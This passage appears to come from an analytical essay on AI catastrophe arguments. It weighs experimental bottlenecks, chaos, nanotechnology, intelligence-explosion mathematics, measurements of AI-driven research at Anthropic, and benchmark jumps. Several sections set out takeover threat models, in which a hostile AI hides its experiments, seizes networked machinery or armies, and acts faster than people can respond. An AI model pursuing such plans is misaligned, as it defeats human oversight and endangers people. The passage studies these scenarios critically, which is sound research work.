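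Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied on 6 October that he needs only the common-sense claim that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point the series will pass humans. In 2022, when GPT-3 failed at sums like adding one trophy to two, Pinker guessed that larger models would not fix this. GPT-4 could do the sum, and an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Alexander also cites studies of rats, primates and birds in which different mental abilities tend to go together. He sees the same pattern in AI models, where the ones that translate best also write the best sonnets.

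This is a strong answer to Pinker's point about intelligence, but not to his point about experiment. Nearly all these examples are tasks a system can do with text alone. The Navier–Stokes equations describe real fluids, but proving a theorem about them needs no laboratory, so the proof is little evidence that thinking could replace experiment in developing fusion reactors or drugs.

Alexander could concede the point, though, without weakening his argument much. People are short of experimental facts too, and an AI that has to outwit them needs only to know more than they do. The shortage matters when the AI's plan requires a particular device to work, because whether it works doesn't depend on how much cleverer its designer is than everyone else.

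Pinker's long reply of 23 November, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), begins with the ending of *AI 2027*, in which an AI spends about three months covering the land with factories and solar panels before it exterminates humanity. An AI with that much industry could run as many experiments as it liked, so Kelly's objection hardly applies to it. Robbins (2026) scores the quarrel in the voice of a novelist in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, giving Pinker one point for calling intelligence a mechanism and not an elixir, and another for claiming that an AI's reliance on human-made chips and electricity is insurance against an apocalypse. The first claim repeats his September argument, and the second concerns whether AI could survive without us. The objection largely depends on how much experiment a superintelligence would need, and neither claim establishes that.

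### Amodei's five limits

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay about the good that powerful AI might do, Dario Amodei tries to work out what would limit such an AI. He borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. For example, extra pilots are little help to an air force that has run out of planes. He thinks we should likewise ask how much extra intelligence helps with a given task, and what runs short once intelligence is plentiful.

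His list of limits starts with both of Kelly's claims. The outside world moves at its own speed, so experiments on cells and animals take a certain amount of time. Some questions need data that don't exist yet. Particle physicists, for instance, have plenty of theories but too few collider results to choose between them. Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than today's computers can. People also impose limits through laws, habits and refusals to cooperate. The last limits are the laws of physics, which forbid travel faster than light and set a minimum energy for some kinds of computation. *Marginal Returns to Intelligence* turns this list into an online simulator.

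Amodei had a well-behaved AI in mind. A hostile one would break the law whenever it could get away with it, so human-imposed limits would hold only as far as people could enforce them. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a reply on an economics blog, predicts slower progress than Amodei does because it treats human and institutional limits as tighter.

Amodei thinks an AI could get around some of the limits over time, for example by designing a better collider or by learning from cells in a dish what used to require live animals. Taking the limits into account, he guesses that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years.

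Ten may sound low for millions of geniuses who each think 10 to 100 times faster than a person. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, shows how it could come about. If a share *w* of a project's time goes on waiting for the world and the rest goes on thinking, then making the thinking *s* times faster speeds up the whole project by a factor of

1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*).

When waiting takes up a tenth of the time, thinking a thousand times faster makes the project about 9.9 times faster, and even instant thinking would make it only 10 times faster. When waiting takes up half the time, the project can never go more than twice as fast. But the formula assumes that the AI runs the same experiments, in the same order, as people would. A better scientist might need fewer experiments or run more of them at once, which would shrink *w*. Anyone who expects an AI to invent things very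 quickly therefore has to argue that the waiting would be short.

In *Dario Amodei: Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion of Amodei's essay on the forum LessWrong, one commenter doubted that anyone could be confident there was no way to speed up the experimental bottlenecks or get around them. Another expected nanotechnology to remove the delay in experiments, and thought that humanlike robots would in any case make them at least ten times faster than working through people. The appeal to nanotechnology is circular if the AI needs the experiments to develop it. Robots are a better answer, though they would not make cells divide faster.

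### What chaos does to forecasts

The limit set by chaos can be put into numbers. In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. If a forecaster measures the present state with an error of δ₀, the error after a time *t* is roughly

δ(*t*) = δ₀e^(λ*t*),

where λ is the rate at which errors grow. The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size Δ, and this happens at time

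*T* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

Measuring a thousand times more precisely divides δ₀ by 1,000, which adds ln(1000)/λ, or about 6.9/λ, to the useful life of the forecast. The gain is the same whether the forecast used to last an hour or a month. A millionfold improvement adds only twice as much. If errors double every two days, λ is about 0.35 per day and a thousandfold improvement adds about 20 days. The gain would be smaller in the real atmosphere, because errors in small features such as single thunderclouds grow much faster than errors in large weather systems.

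Google DeepMind's hurricane model, published in *Nature* in August 2026, is an example of what AI has gained in practice. Its three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, Agence France-Presse reported that November in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*. An extra day is extremely useful to a city deciding whether to evacuate. In the formula, with errors doubling every two days, a forecaster would gain a day by cutting the starting error by about 30%. The comparison is rough because hurricane forecasts also go wrong through faults in the models, and a better model can improve them without better measurements. The extra day shows that the existing data could still yield better forecasts.

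Wars, markets and elections may not follow this equation, but errors in predicting them also build up. An AI that corrected its course as it went could manage without long forecasts, but it would need a steady supply of observations from cameras, instruments or informants.

Chaos is less of an obstacle to inventors, who can choose what they build. Engineers prefer systems in which small errors stay small, and an AI designing a machine would too. It would mostly lack knowledge of how unfamiliar materials and parts behave, and the best evidence on this comes from biology.

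### Fifty years of protein structures

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes, and a protein's shape strongly affects what it does. Biologists used to find the shape by experiment, often by growing protein crystals and firing X-rays at them, which could take months or years for a single protein. In 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 predicted many shapes about as accurately as experiments could measure them. DeepMind later released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, far more than anyone could have measured.

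AlphaFold 2 is awkward for Kelly, because one of the stories he mocked in 2008 had an AI solve protein folding for artificial proteins within hours. Yudkowsky says critics used to doubt whether even a superintelligence could solve the folding problem, and that he has heard this less since AlphaFold 2. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) cites protein structure prediction as a task on which AI spent little or no time at the level of the best human professionals before far surpassing them.

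AlphaFold learned to predict protein structures from the Protein Data Bank, not from physics alone. This public archive opened in 1971 with seven structures and held about 170,000 by the time DeepMind trained the program, nearly all of them determined by experiment. Experiments also showed that AlphaFold's predictions were right, through a regular competition to predict structures that laboratories had measured but not yet published. Computation did replace an enormous number of experiments, but only after half a century of earlier experiments had supplied the training examples and a way to check the answers.

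An AI might repeat this wherever people have already collected many reliable measurements. It would be much harder to do for a technology that nobody has made, because there are no working examples to learn from.

*Contra EY*, a 2022 LessWrong post, argued that an AI could not destroy humanity without trial and error. It pointed out that AlphaFold gave only one stable shape for each protein, although proteins move, and did not cover proteins bound to other molecules. AlphaFold 3 dealt with much of the second problem in 2024, and in November 2026 OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 models could design new proteins, though laboratories still had to find out which of them worked. The need to test has lasted longer than specific limits on what AI can do in biology, which soon go out of date.

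### Machines the size of molecules

Self-replicating nanotechnology is the hardest case for defenders of the argument. It would consist of molecule-sized machines that could build things with atomic precision, including copies of themselves. Yudkowsky has used it as his standard illustration for years. In *AGI Ruin*, the 2022 essay that *Contra EY* replies to, he calls it his "lower-bound model" of how a powerful AI would kill everyone.

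The illustration is useful to him because an AI with such machines would need only a small foothold in the physical world, from which it could build its own industry. It would not have to seize factories, recruit an army or keep human workers alive to run the power stations. Because one invention would supply physical means, speed, secrecy and self-sufficiency, the illustration depends heavily on whether the machines are possible and whether an AI could design them without years of experiments. As with Bostrom's scenarios, a method that would not work does not establish a minimum for what such an AI could do.

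The American engineer K. Eric Drexler popularised the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986), where he called the machines assemblers. Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering a new form of carbon, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that they could never work. He thought a machine would have to control all the surrounding atoms to put one in exactly the right place, and there would not be room for the fingers it needed. He also argued that atoms would stick to the fingers and not come off.

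Drexler replied that he had never proposed any fingers. His machines would hold reactive molecules in position and let chemistry join them, and enzymes and ribosomes already build complicated molecules inside cells without fingers. In an exchange that *Chemical & Engineering News* published in 2003, Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, which rules out making many useful materials, including steel and silicon crystals. He did not believe that pushing molecules together without water would reliably produce only the intended reaction.

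Living cells show that self-replicating molecular machinery is possible. But bacteria evolved through billions of years of trial and error, and they can't make most of what a factory makes. Drexler and Smalley's underlying disagreement was over whether engineers could get far beyond biology, using harder materials and making a wider range of products. Both knew a great deal of the relevant science, but neither could settle the question by argument.

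*A Matter of Size*, a 2006 report by a committee of the US National Research Council, concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what reactions, error rates, speeds or efficiency atom-by-atom manufacturing might eventually achieve. It did not rule the technology out, and it favoured funding experimental demonstrations. In 2023 the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, found simulations of how diamond structures might be built this way, but no laboratory that had done it. Nobody therefore has a stock of measurements like the one that made AlphaFold possible, though the lack of a demonstration doesn't prove that the technology is impossible, especially as few people were trying.

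*Contra EY* uses the history of technology to estimate how long the missing experiments might take. Lockheed designed and built the P-80 jet fighter in 143 days, and Moderna made its first batch of COVID vaccine 45 days after scientists sequenced the virus, but both companies were building on decades of earlier work. Technologies that started from almost nothing took far longer. By the post's count, 27 years passed between the Wright brothers' first efforts and mass-produced aircraft, and 36 years between the first synthetic mRNA and a mass-produced mRNA vaccine. The post concludes that an AI would need 30 years or more to develop a new technology of this kind, however intelligent it was.

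These numbers can't support such a firm conclusion. They include years when hardly anyone was working on the problem, or when nobody would pay for it. The post also counts the atomic bomb's development from Einstein's work on relativity, 40 years before Hiroshima, although physicists had no practical reason to attempt a bomb until the discovery of nuclear fission in December 1938. Counting from then gives less than seven years. The post does not separate the part of each delay spent waiting for results from the part caused by shortages of ideas, money or interest, which an AI might be able to make up.

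### Getting by with fewer experiments

Defenders of the argument give several reasons to think a superintelligence would need much less experiment than people do. They often start with the claim that existing data contain far more than we have noticed. Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) makes an extreme version of this claim, that a superintelligence watching webcam video of a falling apple would have thought of general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. It might, but it could not tell from those three frames whether Einstein's theory or Newton's was true, because near the Earth's surface the two differ by roughly one part in a billion, which no webcam could detect.

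Astronomy offers better support for this reply, up to a point. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to predict the position of an unknown planet, and observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of it. He later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit by proposing another planet, Vulcan, which does not exist. Einstein explained the oddity in 1915 using measurements that were decades old, so a major discovery can be made from old data. But Le Verrier used the same method for both planets, and astronomers needed telescopes to find out that only Neptune existed.

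Simulation could replace some of the testing. *Contra EY* identifies two assumptions behind this idea, that a computer can reproduce the physics at all and that it can do so with a reasonable amount of computation. The second is harder to meet for molecular machines. An exact description of *n* interacting quantum particles, each with two possible states, takes 2ⁿ numbers. For 300 particles that is about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Chemists therefore use approximations, which work very well for some molecules and badly for others. Quantum computers or better approximations might extend the range of molecules that can be simulated, and an AI could be much better than people at finding them. Someone would still have to check any new approximation against real molecules.

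An AI might avoid the most doubtful cases by designing with wide safety margins. It doesn't need to know exactly how strong a part is if it makes the part ten times stronger than necessary. Drexler defended his designs partly on these grounds. Engineers have sometimes succeeded with machines they could not fully test. In 2012 NASA lowered the Curiosity rover to the surface of Mars on cables from a hovering rocket stage, a manoeuvre that nobody could rehearse in full on Earth, and it worked the first time. But the engineers had spent years testing the parts, and earlier missions had measured the Martian atmosphere.

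Margins also protect only against problems the designer has thought of. The builders of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge left a wide margin for the steady push of the wind, but in November 1940, four months after the bridge opened, a wind of about 40 miles an hour twisted the deck until it fell into the water. A superintelligence would surely be less likely to miss a problem than they were, but molecular machinery would have many more potential problems than a bridge.

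These replies make it reasonable to expect an AI to need fewer experiments than people would, perhaps far fewer. They don't support a confident claim that it would need none for a technology this unfamiliar. Even a modest programme of experiments would be inconvenient for a secretive AI, which would need laboratories, instruments and staff, and would have failures to hide. It would have much less to hide if companies had already put AI in charge of their laboratories to develop new drugs and materials, because its experiments would look like ordinary research and people would be paying for them. The experiments would still take time, but nobody would have a particular reason to stop the AI in the meantime.

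## Fast takeoff and what it would add

While an AI waits for an experiment to finish, it could work on improving itself. Some defenders of the argument for catastrophe think this matters more than anything it could learn from the experiment. They expect an *intelligence explosion*, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI and each improvement speeds up the next. If the loop ran fast enough, a system about as able as its makers could become a superintelligence before they decided what to do about the original system.

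### From Good to Bostrom

In 1965, Irving John Good imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. His premises imply that machines could keep getting better, but not that they would do so faster and faster. Each machine might be so much harder to design than the last that even a cleverer designer would need longer.

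In 2008 Yudkowsky compared a self-improving AI to a nuclear reactor, because the outcome depends on how many further improvements each improvement leads to. In a reactor, the reaction grows if each splitting atom causes, on average, more than one other atom to split, and dies away if it causes fewer. A tiny difference near that threshold therefore has an enormous effect. He expected AI to end up well above the threshold, partly because he thought human brains were very inefficient at research and human institutions even more so.

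In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote the idea as a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into making the system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to gain one more unit of intelligence. Bostrom supposed that once the AI does the work itself, a system twice as intelligent would supply twice the optimisation power. If recalcitrance stayed the same, intelligence would then grow exponentially, but exponential growth can be slow. The philosopher David Thorstad points out in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that at 2% a year, a thousandfold rise takes nearly 350 years.

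Bostrom therefore also considered what would happen if recalcitrance halved each time intelligence doubled. A system twice as intelligent would then improve four times as fast. In his example, intelligence doubles after seven and a half months, passes a thousand times its starting level just before the 18th month, and then becomes infinite. No real system can become infinitely intelligent, so the equation must stop applying at some point. Bostrom thought that a takeoff lasting from minutes to a few years was very likely, and that a single project would probably gain a *decisive strategic advantage* from it, his term for a lead large enough to dominate the world.

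### When each doubling comes sooner

Economists and forecasters now usually ask how much research it takes to improve the software. Let *S* be the quality of AI software, meaning how much useful work it does on a fixed stock of chips, and let *C* be all the research effort anyone has ever put into it. Suppose that

*S* = *C*^*r*.

Doubling *C* then multiplies *S* by 2^*r*, so *r* is the number of times software quality doubles each time cumulative research doubles. Suppose also that AI does all the research, and that doubling software quality doubles the speed of research, for instance because the company can run twice as many copies of the AI.

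To double *S*, the AI researchers have to multiply *C* by 2^(1/*r*). They start each doubling from a larger total, so each one takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new effort as the one before. But they also work twice as fast as they did during the previous doubling. Dividing the extra effort by the extra speed, each doubling takes

2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. This is less than one only if *r* is greater than 1, so progress accelerates only in that case.

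Ten doublings would make the software 1,024 times as good. If the first takes 12 months, the rest go as follows:

| *r* | Each doubling's length relative to the one before | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 16 days | about 40 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | about 4 months | about 75 months |
| 1 | 1 | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | 512 years | about 1,000 years |

Every figure in the last two columns scales with the length of the first doubling. If the first one took one month instead of 12, all ten doublings would take a little over three months at *r* = 2.

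Progress can also be fast for a while when *r* is below 1. With *r* = 0.8 and a first doubling of one month, the software would be 16 times as good after just over five months, even though each doubling would take longer than the last. Showing that *r* is below 1 therefore rules out an intelligence explosion but not a dangerous burst of progress. Bostrom's falling recalcitrance is more extreme than any row of the table, because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The ratio between successive doubling times, 2^(1/*r* − 1), approaches one half only as *r* goes to infinity.

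### Estimates of *r*

The most detailed estimates come from Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research group in Oxford, who asked in 2025 how fast and how large a software intelligence explosion would be. They used values of *r* from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. At 0.4, each doubling takes nearly three times as long as the one before, and at 3.6 it takes about 40% less time. They also assumed that *r* would fall as the software approached the best possible. They thought it about 60% likely that the explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% likely that it would fit more than ten years into the same time.

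The range is wide because it is hard to tell how much of the past improvement came from researchers. AI companies bought far more chips in the same years that they hired far more researchers. The distinction matters because the model above keeps the number of chips fixed while the number of AI researchers soars. If they all have to wait for the same chips to test their ideas, doubling their number will not double the speed of research.

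Later in 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure whether extra researchers could make up for a shortage of chips, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. One version of their model suggested that they could, which is compatible with an intelligence explosion on existing chips. The other version, which allowed for the growing size of the experiments needed at the frontier, suggested that they could not, in which case the shortage would stop an explosion early.

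People who follow the companies closely also disagree about how much faster researchers would have to work to double the pace of AI progress, and estimates for the same companies in the same year differ by a factor of eight. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses about five times faster, and interprets another forecasting group's model as implying about eight times. Anthropic's own statement about its Mythos model implied something like 40 times.

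### Diminishing returns and other limits

Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that AI could reach roughly human intelligence. He objects to the claim that it would then keep improving at an accelerating rate until it was hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than we are. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs very strong evidence, and that its defenders have not supplied it.

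Thorstad's main reason for doubt is that good ideas get harder to find. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. To keep the number of transistors on a chip doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014, the industry had to increase its research effort about eighteenfold. Thorstad also uses this figure against Bostrom, whose case for AI becoming easier to improve assumed that computers doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort.

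This is a good reply to Bostrom, but it doesn't show that *r* is below 1. The model already includes diminishing returns, since each doubling takes more effort than the last at every value of *r*. Over those 43 years the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled only about four times. If cumulative effort rose in line with annual effort, *r* for transistors was about five. This estimate isn't much of a guide to how fast chips would improve in a takeoff, because AI researchers can't build chip factories by thinking. But it shows that *r* can be far above 1 even in a field where ideas are clearly getting harder to find. The drug figures suggest that *r* can also be below 1, and nobody knows whether AI software is more like transistors or drugs.

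Thorstad's stronger point is that *r* need not stay constant. Even if AI research speeds up for a time, he argues, no one has shown that the speedup could continue through many rounds of self-improvement, as the easy gains run out and physical limits come closer. Davidson and Houlden agree that *r* would fall eventually, so the disagreement is about how far software could improve first. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, which suggests that today's software is far from the best possible, but this doesn't show how much better than a brain a program could be.

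A single bottleneck could also slow the whole process. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the bottleneck at Anthropic was human review of Claude's code. The company could remove it by letting Claude review its own code, but that would also remove a safeguard. A limit on chips would be harder to remove. The Decoder reported that in the most extreme of three futures Anthropic describes, AI improves itself without human help, but the supply of computing power still limits the pace.

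Thorstad's last objection is that better computers do not make programs proportionally more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance. Whether a gain looks linear depends partly on the scale, since a linear rise in chess rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. But he is right that software 1,000 times as good in the sense of *S* need not be 1,000 times as clever. It might only let a company run 1,000 times as many copies. That would be enough for Karnofsky's argument, which relies on the number of AIs, but not for stories about an AI whose ideas no human could understand.

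### How much of the research AI already does

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The figure appears in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes statistics that would let the public follow what AI companies are doing. The share grew more than 25-fold in six months, but it can't keep growing at that rate, because two more doublings would take it past 100%.

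The estimate also can't show how much faster Anthropic is progressing. Claude models supplied the ratings behind it, and people supervised the work. AI could lead a quarter of the tasks yet contribute less than a quarter of the progress, because the tasks people keep may matter most and cheap AI labour may add tasks that nobody would have bothered with before. Even if AI did 26% of a fixed workload instantly, the whole workload would be finished only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The figure also gives no value for *r*, because it measures who did the work rather than what the work achieved.

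METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, tried to measure the pace itself. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear specifications. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main estimate was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

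METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It also saw no strong diminishing returns (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*; RSI is recursive self-improvement). This is the best available evidence against Thorstad, but it covers about a year, whereas his objection is about what happens after many doublings.

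A doubling of the pace is not yet evidence of an explosion, because adding a large new supply of AI labour to a research programme speeds it up once whatever the value of *r*. Only later doublings can show whether the loop sustains itself. Progress can also speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* describes an acceleration of about 90% in April 2024, when AI was doing very little AI research. Companies began building models that reason at length before answering at roughly the same time.

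The public can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence its staff found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. In August the company had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document described a factor above 2 as plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. A factor of 1.97 is consistent with the public statement, but readers would have drawn very different conclusions from the two.

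In *When AI builds itself*, published earlier in 2026, Anthropic wrote of full recursive self-improvement, "We are not there yet." In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

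### A new kind of AI

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains learn, expects a takeoff far more abrupt than anything in these measurements. In his view, today's large language models, the systems behind Claude and ChatGPT, will never become superintelligent. He thinks someone will eventually discover a different kind of program that works more like the human brain, and that it will go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligent within two years at most, and possibly within a single training run.

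Byrnes's evidence is the human brain. Its design has to fit in a genome of about 25,000 genes that also describes the rest of the body, and that design changed little between our common ancestor with chimpanzees and us. Yet people with this brain invented farming, computers and rockets without having evolved to do so. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which language models lack, and that companies are making up for its absence with huge amounts of data, chips and engineering. He guesses that once someone finds this core, at most 30 person-years of further work would separate an impressive system from a superintelligent one, and that a single gaming graphics card would be enough to train a system of human ability.

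In Bostrom's terms, Byrnes expects recalcitrance to be very low after the discovery. On his view, takeoff could be sharp without AI doing any AI research, so estimates of *r* from language models do not rebut it. He thinks the dangerous part would already be over by the time the new AI was good enough to improve itself.

The genome is weaker evidence than it looks. It has to encode how a brain learns, but not what people learn over 20 years from their parents, schools and libraries. A short recipe can also be extremely hard to discover. The claim about the graphics card is more doubtful. A brain has around 100 trillion connections, and storing each as a single byte would take thousands of times more memory than such a card has. A machine might not need most of those connections, but nobody knows. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs that someone could have made years earlier are rare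 in very profitable technologies.

He also expected language models to remain ordinary research tools, more like a good code editor than a scientist, and Anthropic's 26% fits poorly with that prediction. The figure is a reason to trust him less about what language models can't do, though it doesn't refute his claim that they could never found and run a large company unaided. This matters for his case for a sudden jump, which partly depends on language models stalling first.

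*When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence is not good enough to forecast how automated AI research will develop, and that an extreme intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. For the rest of the argument, we can therefore treat a fast takeoff as possible and ask what it would achieve.

### Means that already exist

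A fast takeoff would multiply an AI's intellectual ability but not its physical resources. An engineer who became a thousand times cleverer overnight would have no more steel than before. A fast takeoff therefore settles the disputed step from intellect to physical harm only with a further premise, either that the AI could use its greater intellect to find physical means already within reach, or that it would move too fast for people to react.

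Byrnes makes the case for existing means with Yudkowsky and Christiano's idea of "free energy", their term for opportunities to gain power that nobody has yet exploited. Examples include a profitable trade nobody has made, a chip nobody has secured, or a person nobody has tried to manipulate. The amount of free energy depends on the abilities of whoever is looking for it, just as a street with nothing for an ordinary burglar may have a great deal for one who can open any lock.

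This is plausible, but the amount of machinery in the world limits it. If a human-level AI could gain control of 1% of that machinery, a superintelligence could gain control of at most 100 times as much, even if its software were a million times better. Machines that build more machines could raise the limit, but only as fast as they could build. Until then, the argument depends on enough machinery already existing to cause the harm.

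An AI plainly could disempower people with what already exists. Armies, police forces and power grids already control people's lives, and an AI that commanded them would not need to make anything new. Extinction would be harder to cause with existing means. Thorstad, citing Toby Ord, notes that even someone who used every existing nuclear weapon to try to kill everyone would probably fall far short of an existential catastrophe. An AI might find a better way, but an argument that it would do so relies on an invention, which brings back the question of experiments.

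A fast takeoff would also help an AI gain some means of causing harm more than others. Finding a flaw in a computer system is a mental task, so a takeoff should help enormously with stealing computing power and quite a lot with making money. It would help less with using a bulldozer that has no network connection, because a person has to drive it. A more persuasive AI might recruit that person, though Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that machines can be much more persuasive than people. The premise that intelligence can gain control of machinery is strongest where people have already connected the machinery to a network and given software authority over it.

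Byrnes expects superintelligence to arrive in a world much like today's, which would have few automated factories or armies for it to take over. A slower takeoff would give companies and governments years to build them, but also give people years to notice what the AI was like. The most dangerous combination is a long period of ordinary automation followed by a sudden jump in AI capability. Christiano has suggested that well-behaved AI systems could use such a period to take the profitable opportunities and secure the vulnerable computers first. Byrnes replies that a much more capable AI would find new opportunities that the weaker ones had missed. He may be right about software flaws, but even a much more capable AI couldn't take over factories that hadn't been built.

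### No time to react

An AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a person does nearly three years of human thinking in a day. If it sends a truck on a ten-hour journey, it can do about 14 months of such thinking before the truck arrives, but the journey still takes ten hours, and people have that long to stop the truck. If the AI's plan included building an industry, people would have until the industry was built to intervene, unless the AI could hide the work or stop them from interfering.

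A fast takeoff would certainly give people less time to prepare. METR needed 11 weeks to estimate how fast one company's models were improving, with the company's cooperation. Near the end of the *r* = 2 example, software becomes almost nine times better in 11 weeks, so an assessment that took that long would describe a system far behind the latest one. Regulators who waited for the assessment would act even later. Thorstad accepts that a slower takeoff gives people more time to learn about the AI and respond, and Bostrom had conceded this before him.

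Speed would also weaken the defence that other AI systems might provide. Suppose a rival project follows the same curve as the leader, two months behind. At the start of the *r* = 2 example, the rival's software is about 10% worse than the leader's. By the end, the leader's software is more than six times as good, although the rival is still only two months behind. A small lead could therefore become a decisive strategic advantage in software. If *r* is below 1, a two-month lead matters less and less over time.

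But the rival would still have its chips, and the army guarding them would still have its weapons. A sixfold lead in software might decide a contest between hackers but matter very little to soldiers cutting a power cable. The soldiers would need to know which cable to cut, though, and someone would have to give the order while the AI was still in one place. A fast takeoff makes both less likely, which strongly supports the fourth premise, that an AI could act before people respond. It supports the third premise much less. Having no time to react is fatal only if the AI already controls something that can kill or subdue people quickly, and the speed of its takeoff has little effect on whether it has that control.

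## The hockey-stick argument from past growth

People who expect AI to gain power suddenly often point out that sudden gains have happened before. Scores on hard AI tests stayed near zero and then shot up. Humans hunted and gathered for most of their existence, and then in a few thousand years they built farms, factories and nuclear weapons. Each looks like a hockey stick on a graph, and people who make the hockey-stick argument infer that AI will produce another one.

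Test scores measure ability, though, whereas world output, the value of everything people produce in a year, is closer to a measure of power because it includes food, steel and weapons. Anyone who argues from a steep rise in test scores to a steep rise in AI's power over the world is assuming that ability turns into power, which is the point in dispute.

### Test scores

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of mathematics problems, some of which would take a specialist several days to solve. When the research group Epoch AI announced it in July 2025, the best models scored about 5%. OpenAI's o4-mini led with 6.25%, or three of 48 problems, according to the prediction market page *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4* on Manifold. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* later reported 13% for GPT-5 Pro, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In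 September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a score of 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch now keeps private.

Part of this leap came from repairs to the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed seven others, according to the change log in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. All models scored higher after the repairs and their ranking stayed similar. Digital Applied (2026) infers that the errors had caused correct answers to be marked wrong. Much of the remaining rise reflects real ability. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra also helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240.

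Even a flawless test can turn a steady gain in skill into a sudden leap in score. Suppose that a model's chance of solving a problem depends on the gap between its skill *s* and the problem's difficulty *d*:

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*s* − *d*))).

A model whose skill equals a test's difficulty solves half the problems. If skill starts three units below the difficulty and rises by one unit every two months, the scores over a year would be about 5, 12, 27, 50, 73, 88 and 95%. Although skill rises steadily, the score gains 7 points in the first two months and 23 in months five and six. On a test seven units harder, the same year of progress would lift the score from almost zero to about 2%. Real tests mix easier and harder problems, so the curve bends more gently, but it still bends.

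Epoch AI ran something close to this comparison in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), where models attempted 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and four other models solved none. The task also differed in requiring computer-checkable proofs and limiting each model to $300 per problem. Astra solved five with larger budgets and repeated attempts, which brought the total cost to over $220,000. The same system can therefore solve nearly all of one set of hard problems and very few of another.

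A model's score also depends on how the tester runs it. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, OpenAI reports scores of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra. But ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one that preserves the model's earlier reasoning between steps.

None of this proves that mathematical skill rose smoothly. We have no natural unit for measuring it, so a sharp bend in a test score could reflect either steady progress or a sudden jump.

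### The length of tasks

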